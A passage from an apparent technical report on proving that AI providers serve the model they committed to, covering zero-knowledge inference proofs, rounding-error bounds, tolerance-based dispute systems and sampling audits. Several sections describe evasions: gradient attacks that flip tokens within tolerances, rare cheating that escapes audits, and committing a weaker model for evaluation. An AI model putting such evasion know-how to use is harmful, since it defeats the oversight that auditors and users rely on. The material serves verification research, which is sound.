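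Song's tests easily detected lower-precision arithmetic. When Song simulated FP8 in place of BF16 on Qwen3-0.6B, every affected matrix product exceeded its limit, typically by a factor of at least 55. Those products made up 68% of the computation. Song's design also counts a block as bad if the blocks it closely depends on are bad, which raises the share to 100%. Under this rule, replacing the model with Qwen2.5-0.5B also gave 100%.

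### How unchanged is production?

The model keeps its original weights and number formats, but several things around it have to change, even though Song describes the server as unmodified. On vLLM, using 32-bit sums and scores reduced Qwen3-0.6B's throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%. The committed sampling rule reduced generation speed by another 3.8% to 7.2%. The first version of the recording software slowed generation by 53% to 85%, while a newer version, tested on Qwen3-4B, reduced overall throughput by 1% to 13%.

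The first version of the design also lacks top-k sampling, which restricts the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and user-chosen sampling settings. Many commercial services offer both. Even so, the newer recording software slows the server much less than Sable's integer engine does, and customers get the original model's full quality.

Proving takes much longer than serving, as Song's complete tests show:

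| Model | Samples | GPU | Total time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, earlier prover | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer prover | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer prover | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The first test took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply, and the second about 100 times. The tests differ in hardware and number of samples as well as software, so the newer prover accounts for only part of the improvement. The Qwen3-4B test shows that the prover can handle a larger model, but six samples give little security. Even if four of them checked the same pool of computation, they would miss a reply with half its computation wrong one time in 16.

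Song also tested 13 kinds of cheating on Qwen3-0.6B, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers, a shortened context and an altered reply, and the verifier rejected all of them. For the 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, Song has proved only a component, with public weights and without connecting the proof to the text the server returned.

Song used Lean to check 696 definitions and theorems, including the sample counts in the threshold table. But Lean has not checked the rules for how rounding errors pass through each operation, which distinguish this design from an integer proof. It also has not checked that the software matches the mathematical description.

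### When an honest server cannot produce a proof

Song has two objections to proving an integer stand-in for a floating-point model. The first is practical. When the two models choose different tokens, as they did in the FlashProve tests, an honest provider can't prove the reply it gave.

The second objection is that the refusal can leak information. Whether the two models disagree depends on the hidden weights and on the values inside the model, so an outsider who sees that a proof is missing learns something about them. If a service fails to prove one reply in 2^20 (about a million), someone who sends 2^20 requests has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Zero knowledge requires that a simulator without the secret weights could reproduce everything the outsider sees, but such a simulator couldn't determine which requests should fail.

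This breaks the formal definition of zero knowledge, although a single refusal reveals very little. The leak matters more if refusals are frequent, or if an attacker can find prompts on which two candidate models behave differently.

In the paper on Sable, Solberg replies that exactness requires serving the integer function itself, which rules out refusals caused by rounding. Sable can still abort when a value goes out of range, and for a closed model that abort would be the same kind of leak.

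Song's design keeps the floating-point model but depends on the kernels meeting their contracts. If a kernel breaks its contract on a live request, the proof fails for a reason that depends on hidden values, so the failure again leaks information about them. Song concedes that the design isn't strictly zero-knowledge in that case. Announcing an outage wouldn't help, because its timing would reveal the same information.

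Sable allows exactly one reply to each request, but under Song's design two honest servers can round differently, choose different tokens when scores are close, and both produce valid proofs. The limits in Song's design also don't bound how far the final scores can be from those of an exact calculation, because every check starts again from recorded values.

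## Can a proven error bound replace an exact match?

The fourth route would bound how far the final scores can drift, which Song's rounding contracts don't do. The developer would leave the original model in production, prove the integer model, and also prove that the two models' scores never differ by more than a stated amount. An auditor could then accept a mismatch within that amount as honest and treat a larger one as evidence of a different model.

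The bound has to cover two kinds of error. The GPU rounds its running totals, and the integer model stores weights and activations with fewer digits than the original.

### How far off one sum can be

Rounding changes a number by at most a fixed fraction of its size, called the unit roundoff, u. For 32-bit floating point, u is 2^-24, or about 0.00000006, and for BF16 it is 2^-8, or 1/256.

A dot product of n terms multiplies n pairs of numbers and adds the results. The GPU may round the first product once when it multiplies and up to n − 1 more times as it adds the rest, so that product's relative error can reach about n × u. The standard bound is

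|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|x_1·y_1| + … + |x_n·y_n|).

The denominator accounts for compounding errors, and the bound holds only if nu is below 1. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper on checking floating-point models, derives the same bound for plain sums, with n − 1 in place of n.

A row in Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 numbers. With 32-bit totals, nu/(1 − nu) is about 0.0003. With BF16 totals, nu is 20, so the formula gives no bound. BF16 totals can also be badly wrong in practice. If a program adds 1 to a BF16 total 5,120 times, the total stops at 256, because the next BF16 number is 258 and 257 rounds down to 256.

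Even with 32-bit totals, the bound can be loose, because it depends on the sizes of the products, not their sum. Suppose all 5,120 products are 1 or −1, with random signs. Their sizes add up to 5,120, so the bound is about 1.6. But the products mostly cancel, and the true sum is typically about 72 in absolute value. The bound then guarantees only that the error is at most about 2% of the sum, although the actual error is usually far smaller.

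Yao and colleagues also use a tighter, probabilistic version of the limit, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. It replaces n with about 4√n, which makes the limit 18 times smaller for 5,120 terms. This version holds for each number with a probability of at least 99.93%, so a row of 5,120 numbers could still contain about three exceptions.

Quantization adds much larger errors. If the integer model stores inputs in units of 1/64, each input can be off by 1/128. With 5,120 weights of size 0.02, the weighted errors could add up to 0.8 if they all had the same sign. With random signs, they would typically add up to about 0.006, more than 100 times less.

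### How the bound grows through the layers

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so an error that enters a layer comes out again along with whatever change it causes in the update. If an error of 1 can change the update by at most 0.2, the layer can amplify errors by a factor of 1.2. Over 64 layers, the amplification is

1.2^64 ≈ 117,000.

Every layer also adds its own error. If each layer adds at most ε, the bound on the total error after 64 layers is about 584,000 × ε. An ε of 0.00001 would allow an error of 5.8 in the final scores.

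The worst-case factor can be much larger than 1.2. A single row of 5,120 weights of size 0.02 can turn an error of 1 in every input into an error of 102. Attention has no fixed factor, because it multiplies numbers that all come from the input and amplifies errors more as those numbers grow.

Actual errors don't grow like this. Yao and colleagues compared the internal values of three models, including Qwen3-8B, on different GPUs. The average difference stayed between about 10^-6 and 10^-5 from the first layers to the last, apart from local spikes. The worst case occurs only if the errors in each layer line up in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Random rounding errors hardly ever do this, but a proof that covers every prompt has to allow for it. Yao and colleagues therefore avoid carrying bounds from one operation to the next, which they consider impractical for deep networks.

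### When the top token can't change

A language model's scores for possible next tokens are called logits. If no logit moves by more than e, the gap between the top two can shrink by at most 2e, so the top token can't change if the gap is larger than 2e. With scores of 12 and 11 and e = 0.4, the worst case is 11.6 against 11.4, and the first token still scores higher. With e = 0.6, the second token could score higher.

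The same rule works for sampling when both models add the same random noise to each score and pick the highest total, as in Token-DiFR. The gap is then the difference between the two highest totals.

This rule limits what even a perfect proof could do for Sable. Solberg found that integer conversion shifts the gap between the top two exam answers by roughly 2, so no valid e could be below about 1. A proof could then guarantee a token only if the gap is more than 2, meaning the top token is at least 7 times as likely as the second. With the worst-case error of 5.8 from the 64-layer example, the gap would have to exceed 11.6, making the top token about 100,000 times as likely as the second.

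A bound on the logits is also weaker for a long reply than for a single token. If no logit moves by more than e, the probability of any token changes by a factor of at most exp(2e), at a sampling temperature of 1. These factors multiply, so the probability of a reply of T tokens changes by a factor of at most exp(2eT). With e = 0.01 and 500 tokens, this is about 22,000. A dangerous reply that the integer model gives once in a million tries could appear once in 45 tries in the served model. With e = 0.001, the factor would be 2.7, which would be good enough for most audits.

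This calculation also needs the bound to hold for every text the model could write along the way. Greedy decoding has no such gradual limit, because one changed token can change everything after it.

### Bounds that hold for every input

Researchers have proved such bounds for small networks. QEBVerif, a tool that Yedi Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, determines whether the outputs of a neural network and its quantized version can differ by more than a given amount anywhere in a given region of inputs. It first estimates the difference layer by layer, then uses an exact solver if the estimate is too loose.

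Tracking the difference between the two networks gives a much tighter error bound than bounding each network separately. For example, if the original's output always lies between −3 and 5 and the quantized output between −3.1 and 5.1, these ranges alone would allow a difference of 8.1, even if the two outputs never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input.

The exact solver's work can grow exponentially with network size. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a related problem, deciding exactly whether small changes to one input can change a network's answer, is NP-hard, so no one expects a method that is fast in every case.

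A language model's inputs are also harder to cover. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,182 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A tool can't check them one by one, so it would have to bound the difference over a continuous region that contains them all. That region would include many inputs that no prompt produces, which would loosen the bound further.

A bound over all prompts would be the strongest result for an auditor, since it would cover even rare prompts. I know of no such bound for a large language model, and the layer arithmetic makes a useful one unlikely with present methods.

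### A tolerance for each operation

Error bounds on a single operation are tight enough to be useful because the errors can't grow across layers. TAO, which Yao and colleagues built, checks each operation separately when someone disputes a result.

TAO gives every operation, such as a matrix product or a softmax, two tolerances, one theoretical and one empirical. The theoretical tolerance comes from the probabilistic version of the rounding bound. For the empirical one, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, measured how far the results of each operation differed between GPUs, and multiplied the largest differences by 3 as a safety margin. For transformers, the empirical tolerances are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

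The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights, the list of operations and the tolerances. A provider runs the model and commits to its answer, which stands if nobody objects within a fixed time. Anyone who reruns the model and gets a result that differs from the provider's by more than the tolerances allow can start a dispute. The provider then splits the computation into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each one. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerance, thereby accepting all earlier parts as correct. The two sides repeat this process on the chosen part until a single operation remains.

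The models Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations, so splitting the operations in half each time takes 11 to 13 rounds, while splitting them into 12 parts takes about three. The challenger does between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one run of the model.

For the last operation, the provider must prove that its output lies within the theoretical bound. If the output passes that test but still looks suspicious, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the empirical tolerances. The committee needs an honest majority.

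Most answers go unchecked, so penalties are meant to keep providers honest. The penalty must exceed the money saved by cheating divided by the difference between the chance of getting caught and the false-alarm rate. If a cheaper model saves one cent per answer, 5% of cheating is caught, and there are no false alarms, the penalty must be more than 20 cents per answer.

TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3% and raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs per model. The true false-dispute rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million answers. A new type of GPU or a new software version may need new measurements.

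Yao and colleagues ran the models in 32-bit floating point, not in BF16. BF16's unit roundoff is 65,536 times larger, so the tolerances for a normal production server would probably be much wider.

### How much a cheat can do within the tolerances

Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system. The attacker knew the weights and tolerances, and used gradient-based optimization to change the internal values at many operations at once, keeping each within its tolerance, to make the model choose a particular wrong token. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B as ranges over five groups of target tokens.

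| Tolerance | Attacks that succeeded | Average change in the gap when the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 0% | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Empirical, loosened threefold | 0% | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Rounding bound, probabilistic | 0.6% to 2.4% | 7.3 to 8.4 |
| Rounding bound, worst case | 6.4% to 12.6% | 18.9 to 21.2 |

The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because most of the attacks had difficult targets. For each prompt, Yao and colleagues ranked the possible wrong tokens by how far they fell behind the top token, divided them into fifths and drew one target at random from each fifth. With a large vocabulary, even the closest fifth contains thousands of implausible tokens. Judging by the figures, the targets in that fifth were typically about 18 behind the top token.

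An attacker who can change the gap by 0.8 doesn't need such a target. The same change would swap the top two tokens at any position where the second is less than 0.8 behind, meaning that the top token is less than about 2.2 times as likely as the second. This is common in ordinary text. An attack on the second token might move the gap by a different amount, and Yao and colleagues did not report such a test. Under the probabilistic rounding bound, the attacker could move the gap by about 7, which is more than the typical gap of 5.6 to 5.8 that Solberg measured for the Qwen3 models' exam answers.

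Yao and colleagues argue that the computation for such attacks would cost the provider far more than it would earn from the answer. This is a good reason to expect that a provider won't use them to cut costs, but it may not deter one that wants to hide messages in its output or steer a few important replies.

They also suggest a fixed tie-break rule for tokens with nearly equal scores, so that honest servers always choose the same one. For example, the server could choose the lowest-numbered token whenever the gap is below 0.1. But if one honest server computes a gap of 0.0999 and another computes 0.1001, they will apply different rules. Small numerical differences can still change the choice, but now when the gap is near 0.1 instead of near 0.

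No theorem guarantees that a transformer's output is nearly correct when every operation stays within its tolerance. If each layer amplifies errors by a factor of 1.2, errors of 10^-6 to 10^-5 per layer could add up to between 0.6 and 5.8 in the final scores.

An auditor with access to the weights could therefore use TAO to conclude that a provider did not run a cheaper model or skip part of the computation, but could not rule out that the provider influenced close choices. An outsider can't use TAO on a closed model, because the challenger has to rerun the model.

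### Random tests that accept near misses

Another approach builds the tolerance into the proof system. Many proof systems, including the DeepProve code that Lim and Yong use, rely on a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one random point.

For example, take g(x, y) = 3x + 2y + 1 and add its values for x and y equal to 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the prover claims a total of 14. The prover then sends the sum over y, which is 6x + 4. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 10, add up to 14. It then picks a random x, say 5, and the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) equals 6 × 5 + 4 = 34. The prover sends g(5, y) = 16 + 2y, and the verifier checks that 16 + 18 = 34. It picks a random y, say 2, and computes g(5, 2) = 20 itself. This matches 16 + 2 × 2, so the proof passes.

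The sum-check protocol verifies a sum over k variables, which has 2^k terms, in only k rounds. Each round normally requires exact equality. Dor Bitan and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the verifier accepts approximate equality, and gave conditions on the random numbers under which the protocol remains sound. In principle, a prover could then work with approximate numbers instead of first converting the model to integers.

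However, any test that combines many approximate results has to allow for their combined error, and a dishonest prover can use all of that allowance on one result. Suppose a verifier adds up 5,120 outputs with random signs, and each honest output may be off by 1 unit. The honest errors would typically combine to several dozen units, so the verifier has to accept a total error at least that large. A dishonest prover could then make one output wrong by several dozen units and keep the rest exact.

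The auditor would learn that the result of one large operation is close to correct. The same amplification problem would arise when the auditor tried to use many such results to check the final token.

### Proving how far the served model strayed

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) takes a random sample of requests and proves how far the served model's scores are from those of a more precise reference. It does not prove a worst-case bound.

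The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model. It then serves users in its normal format, such as BF16, and records the scores behind every choice, including the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It sends a commitment to these records with each reply. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer until it has the reply, then reveals itself and demands a proof.

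The prover runs the reference model on the same prompt and feeds it the tokens the served model chose, so that one differing token doesn't change the context for later steps. At each step, the prover computes the total variation distance between the two models' token probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The proof reveals only the distribution of these distances, not the scores or the weights.

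The provider can save storage by recording only which tokens or experts were in the top group. The prover then measures how much the reference scores would have to change to produce the same group. If the reference scores are 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9 and the served model's top two were the first and third, the required change is 0.1, which is enough to make the second and third scores equal.

Guo and colleagues flag a reply if the share of its steps with a distance above one threshold exceeds a second threshold. The table shows the share of steps with a distance above 0.1 across all test replies, and the share of dishonest replies the system flagged on three sets of questions.

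| Promised model | Honest BF16: steps above 0.1 | FP8: steps above 0.1 | Smaller model: steps above 0.1 | FP8 replies flagged | Smaller-model replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3% to 9.7% | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3% to 3.6% | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2.0% to 5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | not tested | 3.0% to 10.3% | not tested |

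One reply is therefore weak evidence against FP8 but often strong evidence against a smaller model. Guo and colleagues propose about 3,000 audits a day and would tolerate up to three flagged replies. If a provider used FP8 for 10% of its requests and the system flagged 1% of those replies, an average of three replies would be flagged each day. The provider would exceed the limit on about 35% of days, and almost certainly at least once within a month.

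The method is much weaker against rare cheating. A provider that used FP8 for only 1% of requests would exceed the limit so rarely that it would have about a 91% chance of going a year without being caught. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. This assumption fits a provider that wants to save money, but not one that changes a few chosen replies.

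The false-alarm rate is also an estimate. The system flagged no honest replies, but there were only a few thousand, so Guo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the largest distances and concluded that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

Recording the scores reduces the server's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. If the auditor checks one request in 100,000, auditing adds at most about 0.9% to the total time.

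In the tests, however, the provider ran the 32-bit reference model inside Intel's TDX, an isolated environment on an ordinary processor, instead of producing a cryptographic proof. The auditor therefore has to trust Intel's hardware. The design avoids special GPUs, but the summary's claim that it works "without trusted hardware" is true only if a zero-knowledge proof replaces the isolated run. That proof would have to cover 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is impractical for a large model.

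A provider could use an integer reference model instead, but it would have to be very close to the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with BF16 less often than FP8 does, so its error could easily hide the difference between serving BF16 honestly and serving FP8. An integer model with 16-bit activations would be more likely to be close enough.

The published algorithm also leaves a gap in sampling. The server draws its own random seed, so it could generate several replies and send the one it prefers. Guo and colleagues exclude attacks that take extra computation, which include this one.

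The method can catch false billing, which users can't detect from the text alone. Some providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens, and the proof checks that the reported token count matches the recorded choices. Guo and colleagues treat invented tokens as a kind of model substitution and did not test this case separately.

An auditor could conclude from these proofs that a provider doesn't routinely use a cheaper model or format. The auditor couldn't conclude anything definite about the replies outside the sample, or use the proofs to apply one model's dangerous-capability test results to another model.

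### Could a proof hide the weights and still show the bound?

The tools that compute bounds normally need the weights, which a closed-model developer won't release. Zhong and colleagues showed that a proof can replace access to the weights, at least for small networks. Their system, PANDA, proves that a network gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of a chosen input.

PANDA builds on CROWN, an established method for bounding networks. CROWN replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one above it and one below it over the range of possible inputs. For example, many networks use the function max(0, z). If z can be anywhere between −1 and 3, the upper line goes through (−1, 0) and (3, 3). At z = 0, this line gives 0.75 while the function gives 0, and this gap loosens the bound. CROWN combines the lines from all the layers to get a limit on the output.

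Checking lines takes less work than finding good ones, so the prover searches outside the proof and proves only that the lines it found are valid. For smooth S-shaped functions, it is enough to check the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. If the line is on the correct side of the curve at all of these points, the curve can't cross it between them.

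For a network with 2.9 million weights that recognizes handwritten digits, PANDA took 226 seconds to produce a proof and about 10 seconds to check it. With smooth activation functions, proving took up to 334 seconds. Running CROWN without a proof takes less than half a second. An earlier system could handle networks with at most about 100 weights.

A developer could adapt this to the fidelity gap by treating the original and the integer model as one network whose output is the difference between them. But PANDA's proving time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. Going from 4 layers of 1,024 neurons to 64 layers of 5,120 would multiply it by 32,000, from 226 seconds to about 84 days. This rough estimate covers a single token and leaves out attention and the model's wider internal layers. The resulting bound would also grow layer by layer, which makes such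 bounds useless.

PANDA converts the network and the CROWN calculation to integers, so its proofs don't cover the floating-point network, as Zhong and colleagues state. In their tests, the integer bounds were usually within a few percent of the floating-point ones, but the largest deviation was 12.6%, on a tiny network with 8-bit precision. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban, another 2026 system, accounts for this rounding in its proofs but takes longer and produces larger proofs. PANDA's test code also leaves out the steps that would hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect those steps to increase the proving time by only a small constant factor.

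If a developer could prove a small enough e for a large model, it would need to do so only once per release. The integer proof for each reply would then need just one more range check per token, to show that the gap between the top two scores is larger than 2e. If the gap were too small at any token, the check would fail and the provider would have no proof for that reply. Outsiders would also learn from the missing proof that the hidden scores were close, the same kind of leak that Song identified in proofs of an integer stand-in.

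## What must a developer change, disclose and keep doing?

All four routes need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer controls the servers and, for a closed model, holds the weights. Publishing a commitment is a small part of the work. The developer must also change how it runs the model, disclose some facts about it, and repeat certain steps after every update.

### Serving the integer model

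A developer who serves the integer model needs new GPU programs, called kernels. GPUs can already multiply 8-bit integers and add the products exactly, but standard software lacks Sable's rounding steps and its method of summing attention values in blocks. Solberg wrote custom kernels for these, and the engine's matrix products still run on a kernel designed for an older generation of GPUs. Supporting a new architecture takes more work. For the Qwen3 models, Solberg had to define integer rules for the extra normalization and for choosing experts, then show that none of the new sums could wrap around.

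Even a small change to the rounding rules requires a new evaluation, and measuring perplexity alone can miss a drop on other benchmarks. On Qwen3-32B, Solberg tried storing the input to each layer's last matrix product in 9 bits instead of 8. Perplexity and MMLU scores improved, but the GSM8K score fell, possibly because the model changed its style of answering. Solberg kept the 8-bit version.

Most of the techniques that make commercial serving affordable should still work. Sable's engine already handles many requests at once without changing any answer. Prompt caching, in which the server stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it, doesn't change answers either, because the stored integers are identical to recomputed ones. It saves serving time but not proving time, because a Sable proof covers every position in the sequence. With greedy decoding, the server can also store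 the proof and resend it when someone repeats the same prompt.

Speculative decoding should work too. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. The integer model allows only one token at each position, so the server can keep the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from the large model's choice. The reply is the same as it would be without the drafts, so the proof doesn't need to cover the small model. With sampling, the usual rule accepts drafted tokens at random, which gets the overall frequencies right but may not produce the token determined by the client's seed. The server would need to compare each drafted token with that one instead.

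The developer can't lower the precision when traffic is heavy, because each number format defines a different integer model with its own commitment and evaluation.

### Keeping production arithmetic reproducible

Cankaya's experiments showed that a developer who keeps floating point and lets an auditor replay requests has to freeze or record the GPU type, weights, parallel layout, software versions and batch sizes. The batch-size log is small. A server that makes 50 passes a second would record about 4.3 million batch sizes a day, or less than 10 MB at two bytes each.

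Preserving the old conditions is harder. If an auditor can ask about any request from the past 90 days, the developer has to keep every software version it used in that time, and either working GPUs of each type or a simulator for them. Prompt caching adds to the log, because the cached values came from an earlier pass with its own batch size. With speculative decoding, the log must also include the number of tokens drafted in each pass.

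The auditor also needs the weights, which developers rarely hand over. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, and 29 co-authors. They knew of no case in which an external evaluator had received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a stricter arrangement for monitoring whole data centres. The operator commits to records of its computations, and inspectors check a random sample. One possible aim is to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models. The records could identify each pass and link it to specific hardware and a specific time, which a proof of an answer doesn't do. But the operator would have to accept physical monitoring and an isolated network. The proposal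 treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" if they mature.

### Recording the computation as it happens

Under Song's design, the developer adds small programs called hooks to the server to copy the inputs and outputs of selected operations without changing them. The server can still use batching, prompt caching and speculative decoding. The proof doesn't count rejected drafts and treats a cached prompt as if the server had computed it in full, so caching doesn't shrink the pool of computation that the random draw can select from.

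The developer also publishes a setup proof with each model, showing that the integers used in later proofs match the raw bits of the weights on its servers. For Qwen3-0.6B, the proof took about an hour to generate on a consumer GPU and a minute to check. If generation time scales linearly with the number of weights, a model with 400 billion weights would take about four weeks on the same card, though several GPUs could probably share the work. The encoded data takes 64 bytes per weight, compared with two for BF16, so a model of that size would need about 26 TB.

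Editing the hidden prompt doesn't change the commitment to the weights, but the current version still repeats the setup proof after each edit, which would discourage frequent small edits. Customers also lose some features, because the first version doesn't return token probabilities and rejects some rules for specifying the format of a reply.

The developer commits to the rounding contract for each operation but doesn't reveal it. Song therefore wants the developer to publish how much computation a dishonest provider could skip while staying within the contract's limits. Song estimated this for Qwen3-4B by leaving the least important tokens out of attention, assuming the provider already knew which those were. This saved 12–15% of the computation with about 4,000 tokens of context, and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking an additional value from the softmax step reduced the savings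 to 6–8% and 19–37%, respectively. For a closed model, only someone with access to the weights could repeat these measurements.

### Supplying a reference model and tolerances

No one can yet prove a useful worst-case error bound for a large model, so a developer on this route would have to use a weaker check. TAO requires the developer to set tolerances and give challengers the weights, and IMMACULATE requires the developer to store the scores behind each token until the auditor has had a chance to ask for a proof.

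The developer has a reason to set the tolerances too wide, because wide tolerances cause fewer false alarms and leave more room to save money. An auditor should therefore repeat the measurements used to set them, on prompts and hardware that the auditor chooses. If the developer loosens the tolerances with each new GPU or software update, the check gradually becomes useless.

### What each route reveals

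Protecting the weights doesn't keep everything else about the service secret.

| Route | Architecture | Number formats | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the integer model | Public in Sable and FlashProve | Public in Sable, including every scale and table | In FlashProve, renewal dates hint at how many requests the developer proves |
| Reproduce production arithmetic | Known to whoever replays requests | Known to whoever replays requests | Batch sizes show how busy each server was |
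| Prove that rounding stays within limits | Approximate dimensions are public, but the design hides the number of layers | Hidden | Dates of model updates and outages are public |
| Check against a reference and tolerances | TAO reveals every operation | TAO's tolerances may hint at them | Public commitments to answers would let outsiders count them |

The FlashProve entry follows from the limit on its hiding commitment, which lasts for at most 16.5 million requests. If a developer published a new commitment every two days, outsiders could infer that the developer proved no more than about 8 million requests a day.

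Details as small as a request number can also reveal traffic. Song's server attaches a random number to each request instead of a running count, because a customer who saw the count rise from 5,000 to 9,000 between two requests would know how many requests other people had sent in between.

### Where developers stand

In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could check claims about AI systems. FAR.AI concluded in *AViD Workshop 2026* that proving which version of a model is running seemed commercially useful and feasible with current methods. Some chips could already attest to the software they run, cryptographic proofs had become much faster over the previous two years, and researchers had a prototype that recomputes outputs despite rounding differences.

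FAR.AI also noted that many of these methods were not ready for large-scale use. Attestation, for example, typically didn't suit the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. FAR.AI funds and promotes such research, so its judgment is better evidence that the idea is technically plausible than that companies will adopt it.

Anthropic had by then publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, and it released FlashProve in November. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to implement it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report. FAR.AI's account of the workshop mentions no similar commitment from any other AI company, cloud provider or government.

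Other developers could build on FlashProve and Sable, because both have permissive open-source licences. But FlashProve's repository is unmaintained, so a company that adopted it would have to maintain and secure the code itself.

### Reasons for and against adopting proofs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists internal security among the possible uses. If an employee or an intruder replaced the model on a server or changed the text on its way to the user, the reply would fail the check against the published commitment, provided the same person couldn't also change the commitment.

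But a company that holds its own weights can detect the same attack by replaying requests, which takes far less computation than proving them. The advantage of a proof is that people can check it without the weights, so fewer employees could steal them.

Customers may want assurance too. Ticong gives the example of a company that tests and approves a model for a task, then receives a different version through a platform such as Microsoft Foundry, which offers models from many developers. If the customer trusts the developer and doubts only an intermediary, the developer can run the model and digitally sign each reply, which takes almost no computation. Song points out that a signature doesn't help a customer who doubts the developer, because it is only the developer's own statement.

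A proof is most useful when the developer is under suspicion. UA.News notes that a laboratory could secretly use a more expensive model to improve its performance figures, or a cheaper one to save money. An honest laboratory could use proofs to show that its benchmark results came from the model it sells, which would put pressure on competitors that couldn't do the same.

Regulators may have more influence than customers. The Spanish-language site ENTER.CO explains that a regulator could require a company to prove, without revealing its weights or hardware, that it serves only approved models. If the rule applied to every provider, none would lose business by being the only one to pay for proofs.

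Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help check compliance with requirements to slow AI development, and FAR.AI describes demand for such checks. Leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer a collective slowdown, but competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Proofs of inference would help only with rules about which models companies may deploy. They don't show how much computing power a company uses for training, which FAR.AI lists as a subject for future research.

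The main argument against adoption is that the first developer to adopt would be at a disadvantage. Sable's integer model takes more GPU time to serve than FP8 under heavy load and scores slightly lower on exams, so a competitor without proofs would have lower costs and better results.

Releases would also become slower. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw may want to change the model or its hidden prompt within hours, but the new commitment wouldn't match the evaluator's report. A sensible agreement would let the developer make the emergency change immediately and have the evaluator repeat its tests afterwards. Until then, customers would know that the tests no longer applied to the model they were using.

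Developers could also no longer change a service without telling anyone. If a commitment covered the whole service, Anthropic could still degrade Claude Fable 5's answers on some AI research, but only if the commitment included the rule for doing so or each proof showed which model had answered.

A proof can also fail when the developer hasn't cheated. Even at Song's target of about one such failure per million replies, a service with 100 million replies a day could have about 95 failures daily. If the developer proved only one random reply in a thousand, it would have about one every ten days. Outsiders couldn't easily tell such a failure from cheating, and it could damage the company's reputation or lead to a contract dispute. Before adopting proofs, a developer would probably want an agreed procedure for investigating failures, such as a confidential replay by an auditor.

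### Proving all traffic, one endpoint or only the evaluation

A developer could limit the costs by using the provable model for only part of its service. The share of the service that the model handles determines what an auditor can conclude.

In the broadest arrangement, every user gets the provable model and the auditor demands proofs for a random sample of replies. If every sampled reply passes an exact check, the auditor can conclude that substitution was rare during that period, so the evaluator's results apply to nearly every user. But a sample that rules out rates above 1% still allows up to 10,000 substitutions in a million replies, so the developer could have treated a small group of users differently. The proofs also don't cover models that the developer's staff use internally.

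A developer could instead offer the provable model at a designated endpoint, a separate address to which customers send requests. This would suit a bank or a government agency that needs to know which model it uses and will accept slightly lower quality. Evaluators could test the same endpoint, and their results would apply to its customers. But if the endpoint handled 2% of the company's traffic, the other 98% could come from any model, even if the auditor checked every reply at the endpoint. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would also choose the ordinary service, so the endpoint would protect its customers but do little for public safety.

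The least demanding option is to produce proofs only during an evaluation. Proving the answers to a few thousand test questions would take little computing power, and ordinary users would notice no change. The proofs would show that every answer the evaluator graded came from the committed weights, so the developer couldn't send the most dangerous questions to a weaker model without the evaluator noticing.

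The developer could still commit to a weaker model from the start, let the evaluator test it, and serve a stronger one to the public. Every proof would be valid, because each covers only one answer to one test question. However many proofs the evaluation produced, they would provide no evidence about the replies customers received afterward.

Double-blind evaluations have the same limit. OpenMined and its partners ran one on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator.

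An evaluator could continue the checks after release by posing as an ordinary customer, as IMMACULATE's auditor does, and asking for proofs only after receiving the replies. This works only if the public service runs the provable model.
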